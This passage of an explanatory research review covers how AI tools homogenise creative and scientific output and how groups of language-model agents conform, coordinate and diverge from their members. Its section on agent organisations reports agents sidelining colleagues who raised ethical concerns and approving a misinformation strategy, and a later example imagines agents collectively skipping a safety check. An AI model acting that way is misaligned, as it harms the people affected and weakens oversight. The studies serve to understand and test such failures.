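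| 12.5% | 0.513 | 0.606 |
| 25% | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 75% | 0.575 | 0.450 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.300 |

The first people to use the tool increase diversity slightly, because their work differs more from unaided work (0.65) than unaided works differ from each other (0.60). Once an eighth of people use the tool, each further user reduces diversity, because their work resembles that of existing users. When more than a quarter use it, the population's work is less diverse than it was without the tool. If the difference between aided and unaided work were less than 0.60, diversity would fall from the start.

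Suppose a reader cares equally about quality and diversity and adds the two numbers. The total is 1.10 if nobody uses the tool, 1.125 if a quarter of writers do, and 0.90 if everyone does. Using the tool improves each writer's own work by 0.10, whatever the others do. If writers care only about the quality of their own work, they will all use it, and the reader will be worse off than if the tool did not exist.

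The effect of one more user on diversity depends on how many others use the tool, as in an interaction. But no writer's story changes because someone else starts using it. The stories are alike because they have a common source, like the ladders in the wind, so making them more varied requires either a more varied source or writers who take less from it.

### Who writes the final version

Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of dividing work between people and AI. Participants either wrote stories of three to five sentences containing three given words, or suggested creative explanations for something strange, such as stars disappearing from the night sky one by one. One person proposed that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars, and another proposed that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter, or something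 like it, drifting across the galaxy.

The researchers collected about 50 answers to each of eight tasks under each of 11 arrangements, or 4,400 in all. Other people rated the quality of the answers, and the researchers measured effort by how long participants took.

With a single AI model, copying its answer produced the largest gain in quality and the largest loss of diversity. Diversity fell less when a person edited the AI's draft or the AI edited a person's draft. Of the ways of using AI, the one that kept the most diversity was having the AI supply ideas and people write the final text. Even if everyone worked this way, diversity would be higher than without AI for the explanations and only slightly lower for the stories. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, diversity was lower for both.

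Other research points to the opposite division of labour. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) summarise earlier findings as showing that AI makes work more alike when it helps with ideas, but largely does not when it refines people's existing ideas. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "refining", which can mean anything from correcting grammar to rewriting the whole text. It seems too early to say which stage people should do without AI.

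In their main study, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the effect of each level of AI use by mixing assisted and unaided answers in the right proportions, without letting participants choose whether to use AI. These estimates could be misleading if people who choose AI differ from those who don't, so they ran a smaller experiment in which participants could accept or refuse help from GPT-5.4. Between 50 and 67 per cent accepted, depending on the kind of help. Diversity was within 3 percentage points of what the mixtures predicted, but quality was 7 to 10 points lower. When the AI supplied only ideas, average quality was 5 per cent below the unaided level. The formula for diversity therefore still works well when people choose for themselves, but the benefit to individuals is less certain.

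### Would it help to use different models?

If everyone's work is alike because it comes from the same model, one remedy is for people to use different models. How much this helps depends on how much the models' work differs. Suppose there are five equally popular models, and two works from the same model differ by 0.30 on average. Two works drawn at random come from the same model a fifth of the time. If works from different models differ by 0.60 on average, the overall diversity is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.54. If they differ by only 0.35, it is 0.34, which is only slightly more than the 0.30 from a single model.

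There is some reason to fear the second case. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which a language model tends to give similar responses each time it gets an open-ended request, and different models tend to give similar responses to one another.

However, Nguyen and colleagues found that a deliberate mixture of models and characters can increase diversity. They used five models and told them to answer as different characters, such as a crime-novel enthusiast who lives in Washington. When people copied the AI's answers, the mixture raised diversity by 44 percentage points for the explanations and 46 for the stories, where 100 is the unaided level. The characters accounted for 24 and 31 of those points, and the additional models for the rest. The mixture made much less difference when people wrote the final text from the AI's ideas, because little diversity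 had been lost in that case.

These figures come from embeddings, which may not match what a reader would notice. As a check, three people sorted batches of 20 explanations into groups that expressed much the same hypothesis. On average, unaided answers fell into 7.5 groups, answers copied from a single model into 1.8, and answers copied from a mixture of ten models and many characters into 7.2. A model's usual answers can therefore be very narrow even if it is capable of much more variety.

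### When originality pays

People who take part in online experiments may accept the first thing an AI suggests because they want to finish. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) offered a bonus for originality to half of the participants and a bonus for technical quality to the other half. In one study 200 people wrote a short story, and in another 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. In each study, a random half of the participants had an AI assistant and could ask it for anything as often as they liked.

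Most people who had the assistant asked it for a complete draft, but few submitted the draft unchanged. The AI's first drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another, on embedding measures, than the versions people submitted. Many of the story drafts began with the narrator waking up somewhere. The final versions written with AI were still more alike than unaided work, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 comparisons.

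The bonus for originality made sales pitches written with AI significantly more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even with the bonus, people who had AI wrote less diverse work than those who wrote alone. The technical quality of their work was also somewhat lower.

People who sought the originality bonus kept asking the assistant for help but used less of what it wrote. In the sales pitches, the typical share of text taken from the AI was 67 per cent, compared with 87 per cent among those rewarded for quality. The bonus works rather like the toll on the narrow roads. Some of its effect may come from competition, though, because only the most original quarter could win it, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus.

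Rewarding originality may not be enough to maintain variety if people can't see one another's work. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students built with Lovable, a service that creates a website from a written description. Each site was for a different business, and the marking scheme rewarded originality and warned against a generic AI look. A computer still sorted 64 of the sites into six visual types. We can't tell how much of the similarity was due to Lovable, because the study had no websites made in other ways for comparison and the number of types ranged from three to twelve depending on the sorting settings.

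The students' satisfaction with their sites, their opinion of the sites' quality and the control they felt they had were all unrelated to how unusual the sites were. People who see only a few works cannot judge how common any of them is, which was also a problem for the raters of Doshi and Hauser's stories.

### AI and the range of scientific research

The largest study of the conflict between individual and collective benefits is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), in which Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. Its classifications matched those of human experts well, and it identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.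 Most of these used older kinds of machine learning, not chatbots.

| Measure | How they measured it | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times more |
| Attention | Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times more |
| Career | Expected years until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33, compared with 8.70 |
| Range of topics | Distance from the centre of a sample of papers to the farthest one | 4.63% smaller |
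| Engagement | How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% lower |

To study careers, they treated a paper's last author as its project leader, the usual convention in these fields. To measure the range of topics, they turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, so that papers on related subjects were close together. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and measured the distance from each set's average position to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The AI papers covered a smaller range in all six fields, and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 narrower specialities.

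If ten papers cite the same study, they form 45 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If this happens in 9 pairs, engagement is 20 per cent. If engagement were 22 per cent lower, it would happen in about 7 pairs. Hao and colleagues think this pattern arises because researchers who use AI concentrate on a few popular problems without building on one another's work, which makes duplicated work more likely.

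They also found that AI papers were more common on topics with plenty of data, and that a topic's funding or earlier popularity made little difference. This may explain the narrower range, since AI is less helpful for questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Although AI papers as a group stay closer together, the papers that cited an AI paper covered slightly more ground (3.46 per cent) than those that cited a conventional one.

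### Could the choice of who uses AI explain the results?

Scientists choose whether to use AI, and the most successful ones may adopt it sooner. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found that AI users published more and were cited more. They took this as evidence that AI contributed to the advantage but acknowledged that they could not fully establish cause and effect. These scientists may still have differed in ambition or in whether their laboratory had good data.

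Another problem is that the study, in its career data and apparently elsewhere, counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI user. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, an author of 2 papers would have a 2 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, and an author of 50 papers would have a 39 per cent chance. AI users would then appear more productive even if AI had no effect on anyone's output. The ratios of 3.02 and 4.84 therefore probably overestimate what a scientist would gain by starting to use AI.

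Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, but this difference was statistically weak. The career analysis also left out everyone who was still publishing after 2022, so it cannot show how chatbots affect careers. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 on other teams. Juniors who get a place on a team that uses AI may therefore be promoted faster, but there may be fewer places.

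Selection could also account for some of the narrower range, because the people who take up AI may be those who already work on topics with plenty of data. Measuring range by the distance to the farthest paper also has a weakness, because the result depends on a single unusual paper in each sample. But AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by entropy, which reflects how all the papers are spread across topics.

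The bigger problem is that Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, rather than comparing science today with what it would have been without AI. Their statement that adopting AI "shrinks" the range of topics therefore goes beyond their evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning implies that a group that makes up 0.75 per cent of all papers can hardly reduce overall diversity, and may even increase it if its papers are unlike the rest. The study does suggest that the range of topics could narrow if AI papers became the majority and their topics stayed as narrow as they are now.

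### When less variety does no harm

Similarity is sometimes harmless or even useful. If a thousand people use the same AI model to write wedding speeches, each set of guests will usually hear only one. When a question has a single correct answer, everyone should give it. Hao and colleagues point out that overlapping research can help scientists check one another's results and solve important problems sooner.

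Conventional work can also be more popular. Boussioux and colleagues cite research in which people preferred typical product designs at first sight, and such designs could sell better. After seeing the designs repeatedly, people preferred the unusual ones. A small café may therefore lose nothing by having a website that looks like many others, as long as most visitors see it only once, to check the opening hours.

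Average novelty can also fall while total novelty rises. Boussioux and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found this in 2025 on a platform where artists share their work. Artists who used AI produced less novelty per piece but made so many more pieces that their total novel work increased. Suppose 100 artists each make 10 pictures a year and 10 per cent are novel, which gives 100 novel pictures. If AI lets each artist make 20 pictures but only 7 per cent are novel, there are 140. People looking for new styles then have more to find, even though a few pictures chosen at random will include fewer novel ones on average.

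Collective diversity is an average too, so it can fall without anything disappearing. If a library of 100 completely different books acquires 100 copies of one new book, the average difference between two books drops from 1 to about 0.75, even though readers can still borrow every original book and one more. Variety is lost if the copies displace other books from the shelves, or if people write the new book instead of the different ones they would have written. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each person wrote one story, so a story based on an AI idea replaced an unaided one. Hao and colleagues drew samples of equal size, which leaves out any extra papers that AI helped scientists write.

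### Estimating the loss before release

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, and developers would have to repeat them for every new model. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) propose a test that needs only a set of human answers and a set of model answers to the same task. They divide the diversity of the model's answers by the diversity of the human answers. A ratio of 1 or more means the model's answers are no more alike than people's. The human baseline is necessary because people also give similar answers, especially in tasks that allow little variety.

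For example, 95 people wrote slogans for a new smartphone. Pairs of their slogans had an average similarity of about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their diversity was about 0.40. Pairs of slogans from GPT-5.4 had an average similarity of about 0.93, so their diversity was about 0.07. The ratio of GPT-5.4's diversity to the people's is therefore about 0.18.

Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on slogans, short stories and new uses for everyday objects. All nine ratios, one for each model on each task, were below 1. Fifty answers per task were enough, since the similarity estimates changed by at most about 0.1 per cent between 40 answers and 50. Telling the models to adopt different personalities raised eight of the nine ratios, and GPT-5.4's ratio for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93.

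The result depends on what counts as similar. For uses of everyday objects, Claude's ratio was 0.31 when Azad and Baten compared embeddings, but 0.72 when they counted how often two answers proposed the same use. To learn anything from the test, a developer first has to decide which kind of repetition matters.

Azad and Baten also estimate how much of the value of being distinctive a user would lose. If d is the amount by which the model's average similarity exceeds the human average, and X is the number of other users, the share lost is 1 − e^(−dX). For GPT-5.4's slogans, d is 0.33, so the loss is 28 per cent with one other user and 96 per cent with ten. This seems too pessimistic, because the formula treats a difference in average similarity as the chance that one slogan makes another redundant. Even if d were 0.01, the formula would give a loss of 99 per cent with 500 other users. The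 ratio is a better guide because it doesn't require this assumption.

The test also does not measure how people use the model's answers. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, answers copied from a single model had 33 per cent of the diversity of unaided answers. When people wrote their own answers from ideas that the model supplied, the figure was 98 per cent. A test of the model alone would have greatly overestimated the loss of diversity in the second case.

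Nguyen and colleagues therefore include the AI's influence in their predictions. They treat assisted work as a mixture of answers from the AI and answers from people. If the AI's share is one half, everyone using the tool has the same effect as half the people copying its answers and the other half ignoring it. Suppose the figures of 0.30 and 0.65 in the invented example describe the AI's own answers. Collective diversity would then fall to 0.30 if everyone copied them, but only to 0.55 if the AI's share were one half.

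A developer can't know this share for a new model, but can estimate it from an earlier experiment in which people used another model in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by leaving out one arrangement at a time and predicting its diversity from the others. The typical error was 0.016, about half the error they got using only the number of users. All the predictions were for tasks already studied with other arrangements, so the method may be less accurate for new tasks or for people who chat freely with a model.

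## 2024 to 2026: how groups of AI agents behave compared with their members

In the experiments with stories and slogans, people's work became more alike because they drew on the same model, even though they never saw one another's work. AI agents can also respond to one another. An agent is an AI model that takes actions in steps, often with tools and alongside other agents. A company might use one agent to plan a program, several to write it and another to check it. Developers test most models one at a time, so since 2024 researchers have put them in groups to see whether such tests predict what a group will do. In many of these experiments, the models called agents only choose between two words.

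### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" or "cats" and "dogs". In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each started with one of the two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds and could not see its own previous answer. The prompt contained no instruction to agree with the others.

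When groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently ended up supporting self-identification. When only 30 per cent of agents started on that side, some runs ended with the group supporting self-identification and others with nearly everyone supporting biological sex classification. When 10 per cent did, virtually every run ended in support of biological sex classification. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always returned to renewable energy, however few agents supported it at first.

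A single rule fitted almost all the models and pairs. If m is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports the second option to +1 when everyone supports the first, the chance that an agent picks the first option is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The number β measures conformity, or how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent picks at random. The number h measures bias and is positive if the model leans towards the first option.

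Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks the favoured option with probability ½(tanh 0.2 + 1), or 60 per cent. If 48 of the 50 agents oppose that option, m is −0.92 and the probability falls to about 4 per cent. That amounts to about two agents in 50, the number who already support the option, so the group stays where it is. About 96.5 per cent of its members oppose the option that each would be more likely to pick if opinion were evenly divided.

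A stronger bias removes this stuck state. The table shows what the rule predicts when all the agents start against the favoured option, assuming for simplicity that they all choose again at the same time.

| Round | Support for the favoured option if h = 0.1 | Support if h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | 3% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 63% |
| 7 | 3% | 99% |

In the right-hand column, each agent that changes its answer makes the next one more likely to change, until nearly all have. In the middle column, too few agents change to start this process.

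The same conformity can help a group. With β at 2 and h at 0.1, a group that starts evenly split tends to end with about 99 per cent support for the favoured option, even though an agent facing an even split picks it only 60 per cent of the time. If that option is right, the group does much better than its members would alone. Groups usually settle on the favoured option if they start with more than about 40 per cent support for it, and on the other option if they start with less. If 50 agents choose their first opinions by tossing a coin, they start below that threshold about 6 per cent of the time, although chance can still move a group across it later.

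### The magnet model

Physicists already knew this rule from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. The model treats iron as a huge number of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and each responding to the average direction of all the others. β is high when the iron is cold, because heat knocks the tiny magnets out of line, and h is the strength of an external magnetic field. If β is above 1, the tiny magnets line up, and a weak opposing field may not turn them round. The laws of physics likewise allowed either direction in Anderson's crystals, and only a crystal's history could explain which one it had.

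Agents have little else in common with iron. The model fits because each agent responds to the average opinion of the rest, so it doesn't matter which particular agents hold which view. It also gives the largest bias at which a group can stay stuck:

h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

(The function artanh reverses tanh.) When β is 2, this comes to 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27, so a group can get stuck when h is 0.1 but not when it is 0.4. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 randomly chosen pairs for each model, starting each group with 95 per cent of its agents against the favoured option. The formula separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered. By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

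A temporary influence can also have a permanent effect. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported biological sex classification, to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn ones were removed. In a similar test on renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present. With β at 2 and h at 0.1, the model predicts that it takes at least 15 stubborn agents to switch 50 ordinary ones permanently. The ordinary agents do not remember the stubborn ones, but each can still see the answers the others gave under their influence.

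### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group collectively misaligned. "Misaligned" usually describes a system that does not act as its designers or users intend, but here it means that the group supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. A group that would normally settle on cats but gets stuck on dogs counts as misaligned, even though nobody is worse off. On a contested political question, people disagree about which outcome is bad. These results are therefore reversals between levels only if we take the model's default as the measure of good.

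The researchers estimated h from answers that agents gave while looking at a list of other agents' opinions, so the experiment doesn't quite compare groups with agents tested alone. A model that reliably gives one answer in private might have a small h on this measure, and a model whose private answers vary might have a large one.

The task strongly favoured conformity, because the prompt contained only the opinions' names and a list of the other agents' opinions, and the agents could not ask for reasons. For models that can reason step by step before answering, the researchers turned this off or set it to a minimum. The S-shaped rule held under five wordings of the prompt, but β and h changed somewhat, so a group that gets stuck on a pair under one wording might not get stuck on it under another.

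Groups may also recover in other settings. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had agents judge security alerts. Two alerts that an agent judged almost identically by itself could lead to quite different decisions in a group, but when the researchers removed a source of one-sided pressure, the average decision drifted back towards its earlier level. The agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. De Marzo and colleagues had found that this model did not get stuck on the gender question, so the two results may be compatible.

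### How many agents can agree?

Two years earlier, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had run a simpler version in which the agents had no reason to prefer either option, so the only question was whether the group would reach complete agreement. *Science Advances* published their study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, in 2026.

Unanimity gets harder to reach as the group grows. If β is 2, each agent still picks the other option about 2 per cent of the time once nearly everyone agrees. In a group of 50, that means about one dissenter on average, so the group will often be unanimous. In a group of 1,000, it means about 20, so the group will almost never be unanimous. To keep the expected number of dissenters at about one, β has to be at least half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

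For most models, conformity also weakened as the list of other agents got longer. The researchers estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they found no limit up to 1,000, the largest group they tried. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest models tested at that size, never reached agreement in 20 attempts.

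De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the size at which informal human groups supposedly stop holding together, 150 to 300 people. But people in such groups know each other and have to get along, whereas these agents only read a list of choices. De Marzo told Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that the results show one basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

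In both studies, more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely, which is more worrying than the size of the groups. In the 2026 experiment, conformity also no longer weakened in larger groups. Across three models and groups of 20 to 500, β stayed level or rose slightly and h tended to shrink, which would make larger groups easier to trap. These results come from tasks in which following the majority has no downside, so they may not hold when a capable model has good evidence that the majority is wrong.

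### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also settle on a convention when they interact only in pairs. In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent can look back at its last five encounters. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in 2025 that whole groups come to use the same word, although no agent is trying to make the group agree.

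Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, compared the words that groups settled on with the words agents chose before their first encounter. Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference their members already had, developed one when members had none, or reversed their members' preference. With the words "straight" and "gay", for example, a single Llama agent was more likely to start with "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

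The way agents respond to experience can give a group a bias that its members seem to lack. An agent might choose equally between two words when it has no memory of earlier rounds, yet be quicker to abandon one of them after a failed match. Testing only an agent's first choice would not reveal this difference.

The outcome then becomes more certain as the group grows. In groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest of four group sizes to 100 per cent in the largest. A slightly biased coin gives some idea of why. If it lands heads 51 per cent of the time, heads will be in the majority in about 54 per cent of sets of 25 tosses, but in about 98 per cent of sets of 10,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and pair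 of words. A test with 20 agents could therefore suggest that either word might win when only one would in a large deployment.

Flint and colleagues simulated their groups from a table of probabilities instead of running a language model 10,000 times in every round. An agent that remembers up to five encounters in a game with two words can have only 1,365 different memories, so they recorded how likely the model was to choose each word with each memory. The collective bias was therefore already implicit in how a single agent responds, and could be found by testing that agent with every possible memory and then working out what happens when copies of it meet. The bias is emergent in Bedau's weak sense at most, and tests that examine only an agent's first move miss it. Testing every possible memory is practical for a game with two words, but not for agents that read one another's emails.

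### Seven agents and a scarce resource

Agreement is a problem when agents all want the same thing and there isn't enough of it. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of 100 regulars turn up. They all decide at the same time whether to go. If they all expect the bar to be quiet, they all go and it is packed, but if they all expect it to be packed, nobody goes. Any forecast that everyone believes turns out wrong, so the regulars do better if their forecasts differ.

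In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a shared resource, such as charging points or room on a wireless channel. The agents used tiny, old models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In each round, a model read a list of how many agents had recently tried to use the resource, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next number. A separate program turned this prediction into a probability that there would be room. "Followers" tended to try when the forecast was good, and "anti-followers" when it was bad. At a forecast 10 per cent chance of room, a complete follower would try 10 per cent of the time and a complete anti-follower 90 per cent of the time. In some versions these dispositions changed with experience, and in the most elaborate one, agents with similar dispositions also formed groups.

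The most quoted result comes from this last version, in which the resource had room for only one agent. The system was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, and followers won 84.2 per cent of the time. Johnson counted holding back as a win whenever the resource was overloaded, so an agent that never used the resource would win every overloaded round. The followers' win rate therefore doesn't show that a few agents profited while the system failed.

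An invented example shows how both figures can be high at once. Suppose a group has three followers, three anti-followers and one agent that tries half the time, and the forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of room. On average 3.5 agents will try, so the system will be overloaded in about 99 per cent of rounds. The followers will hold back nine times out of ten and win about 89 per cent of rounds, but they will hardly ever use the resource. If the agents need it to recharge their batteries, they are all doing badly.

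Johnson's conclusion that simple agents do better when resources are scarce also depends on how the agents were compared. The simplest agents ignored the forecasts and tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With seven agents and room for one, each tried a seventh of the time, which would overload the system in about 26 per cent of rounds (1 − (6/7)⁷ − (6/7)⁶ = 0.26). They did well because someone who knew the capacity had set them to the right rate, and the other agents had no such help.

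The more elaborate agents began to do better than the others when the system had room for four of the seven, and they almost never overloaded it when it had room for five or six. With room for five, random agents would overload it in about 36 per cent of rounds. But the agents that formed groups averaged only three or four attempts regardless of capacity, so they left some of it unused, which a count of overloads does not measure.

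Grouping reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points when there was room for two, because it stopped all seven agents from moving together. But outside code assigned the groups, and the models had no information about other agents. Johnson acknowledges that it is unknown whether agents would form such groups by themselves. Models this small provide little support for the title's claim about intelligence. For larger models, Johnson relies on separate work by Dhwanil Mori and colleagues, in which more capable models did worse in the same game.

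### Organisations of agents

AI agents used for work usually have different jobs and a common goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running the same model, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a business plan as a consultancy, each based on a case in which American regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and the real case had involved discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

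Each result received a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. Language models scored the business plans, judging ethics by the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Software scored higher on ethics if it recommended less misinformation or missed fewer cases of sepsis. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
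|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations of agents achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically on all three kinds of task. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this accounted for only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap in the business plans. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing their source found an ethics gap of 0.34, compared with 0.43 when language models did the rating.

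Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and an agent that had to produce a financial projection did not consider whether the plan was legal. Some agents raised concerns by email, but others ignored these agents and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for promoting misinformation even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

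Interaction between the agents explains only some of this behaviour. Leaving out agents who object is part of it, because the effect of one agent's warning depends on how the others respond. But a single agent that saw only the financial projection might ignore the law too. Giving one agent the same narrow pieces in turn would help to separate the effect of interaction from the effect of seeing only part of the problem. The researchers did ask the single agent to imagine a discussion among the same roles, which makes it less likely that role-playing alone caused the gap.

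The gap also depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in two of the three settings but was just as large for news articles. The researchers found no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, though GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even as a single agent. They conclude that the alignment of single agents does not carry over to organisations by default. The evidence supports this for some models and tasks, which is enough to make testing the organisation worthwhile.

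### Interaction or shared bias?

Copies of the same model may agree because they influence one another or because each would have given that answer anyway. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two by starting several groups with different average opinions and checking whether the final average depends on the starting one. If the agents only average one another's views, a group that starts 10 points higher should end 10 points higher, so a plot of final averages against starting averages should have a slope of 1. The slope should be 0 if the model's own belief decides the outcome, because every group would end in the same place.

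For example, when the question was how much of the Earth's surface is water (about 71 per cent), groups of Qwen agents ended up near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, so their slope was 0. Groups of DeepSeek and Gemini agents stayed near their starting figures, with slopes of about 1. On debatable questions, such as remote work, groups of all four models that Yang tested averaged their members' opinions. Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that agents reach consensus because of a built-in bias towards accuracy, but Yang argues that this confuses the two processes.

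Averaging is more social, but it isn't always better. A group that moves to 71 from any starting point is more useful than one that accepts 15. In the magnet model, a strong bias towards the truth protects a group from a bad start. The test therefore shows where a consensus came from but doesn't measure whether it is good.

Yang also found that one agent's influence on another poorly predicts how a group behaves. DeepSeek agents moved the furthest towards a single neighbour's number, yet remained far apart in written discussions among six agents. Claude and GPT-5.5 agents moved the least towards a single neighbour but nearly always converged in the discussions. The results come from a single-author preprint with few runs per condition, but they suggest that testing agents in pairs can be misleading, much as looking at pairs was with Bar-Yam's three lights.

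Another approach is to remove anything the agents might already agree about. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), agents choose among meaningless five-letter labels whose order changes every time, and the prompt doesn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement. A model could still be slightly more likely to choose certain strings of letters, so it would be sensible to repeat the experiment with different labels.

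These explanations are harder to separate outside a controlled experiment. Suppose that 1,000 agents at a company can send one another messages, and 600 of them start to skip a safety check. Many of the 600 may be following others, but some might have skipped it on their own because the agents have similar instructions and training. Measuring how much of the behaviour is conformity would require running the same agents again without any way to communicate.

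### When groups do better

Groups of agents can also be better than their members. If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The vote is right only 80 per cent of the time if a shared bias leads them all to make the same mistakes, or if the second and third agents copy the first. Agents that copy should answer before they see one another's answers. Agents that share a bias would still make the same mistakes, so they need different models or different information.

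In a discussion, unlike a vote, one agent can point out an error that the others missed. Flint and colleagues cite work by Yilun Du and others in which debate between agents made their answers substantially more accurate. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) list further benefits, such as combining partial information and dividing work among specialists, and pair each with a risk. For instance, agents that learn quickly from one another can also quickly pick up one another's bad habits.

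The experiments leave out so much that it is hard to say which effect will be more common in practice. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a real society of agents would need individual objectives, shared rules, freedom to decide and a large population that interacts over time. They think no existing study has all four. The naming game, for example, has identical agents and only two words.

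## Where the question stands in 2026: judging an AI by its answers, its policy or its aggregate effects

Suppose a driver asks an AI model to write an appeal against a parking fine. We can judge the model by that letter, which might be accurate and persuasive or might cite a law that does not exist. We can judge its policy, the rule it follows for everyone who makes that kind of request, including people who want help with a lie. Or we can judge the aggregate effect of all the letters it writes, which might overwhelm the appeals office. These judgements can differ, because an honest, accurate letter can still add to a backlog that harms everyone with a fine.

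### The single answer

Most tests of AI models score single answers, for good reasons. A tester can read an answer, check it against the facts and put the same request to another model. If an answer cites a non-existent law, the tester knows which model made the mistake and which company can correct it. Harm that builds up across a society is harder to trace. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, points out that automated processes can harm society even when no one is mainly responsible. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe systemic risks that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

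We can also judge an answer by what was knowable when the model gave it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, compares this with the law of negligence, which considers what a person could have known at the time, not simply whether things turned out badly. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, anyone judging by results would have to call the old system misaligned, even though it had done what its designers wanted. He therefore thinks people should assess alignment against a target fixed in advance. Judging by results can also miss a misaligned system that happens to do no harm.

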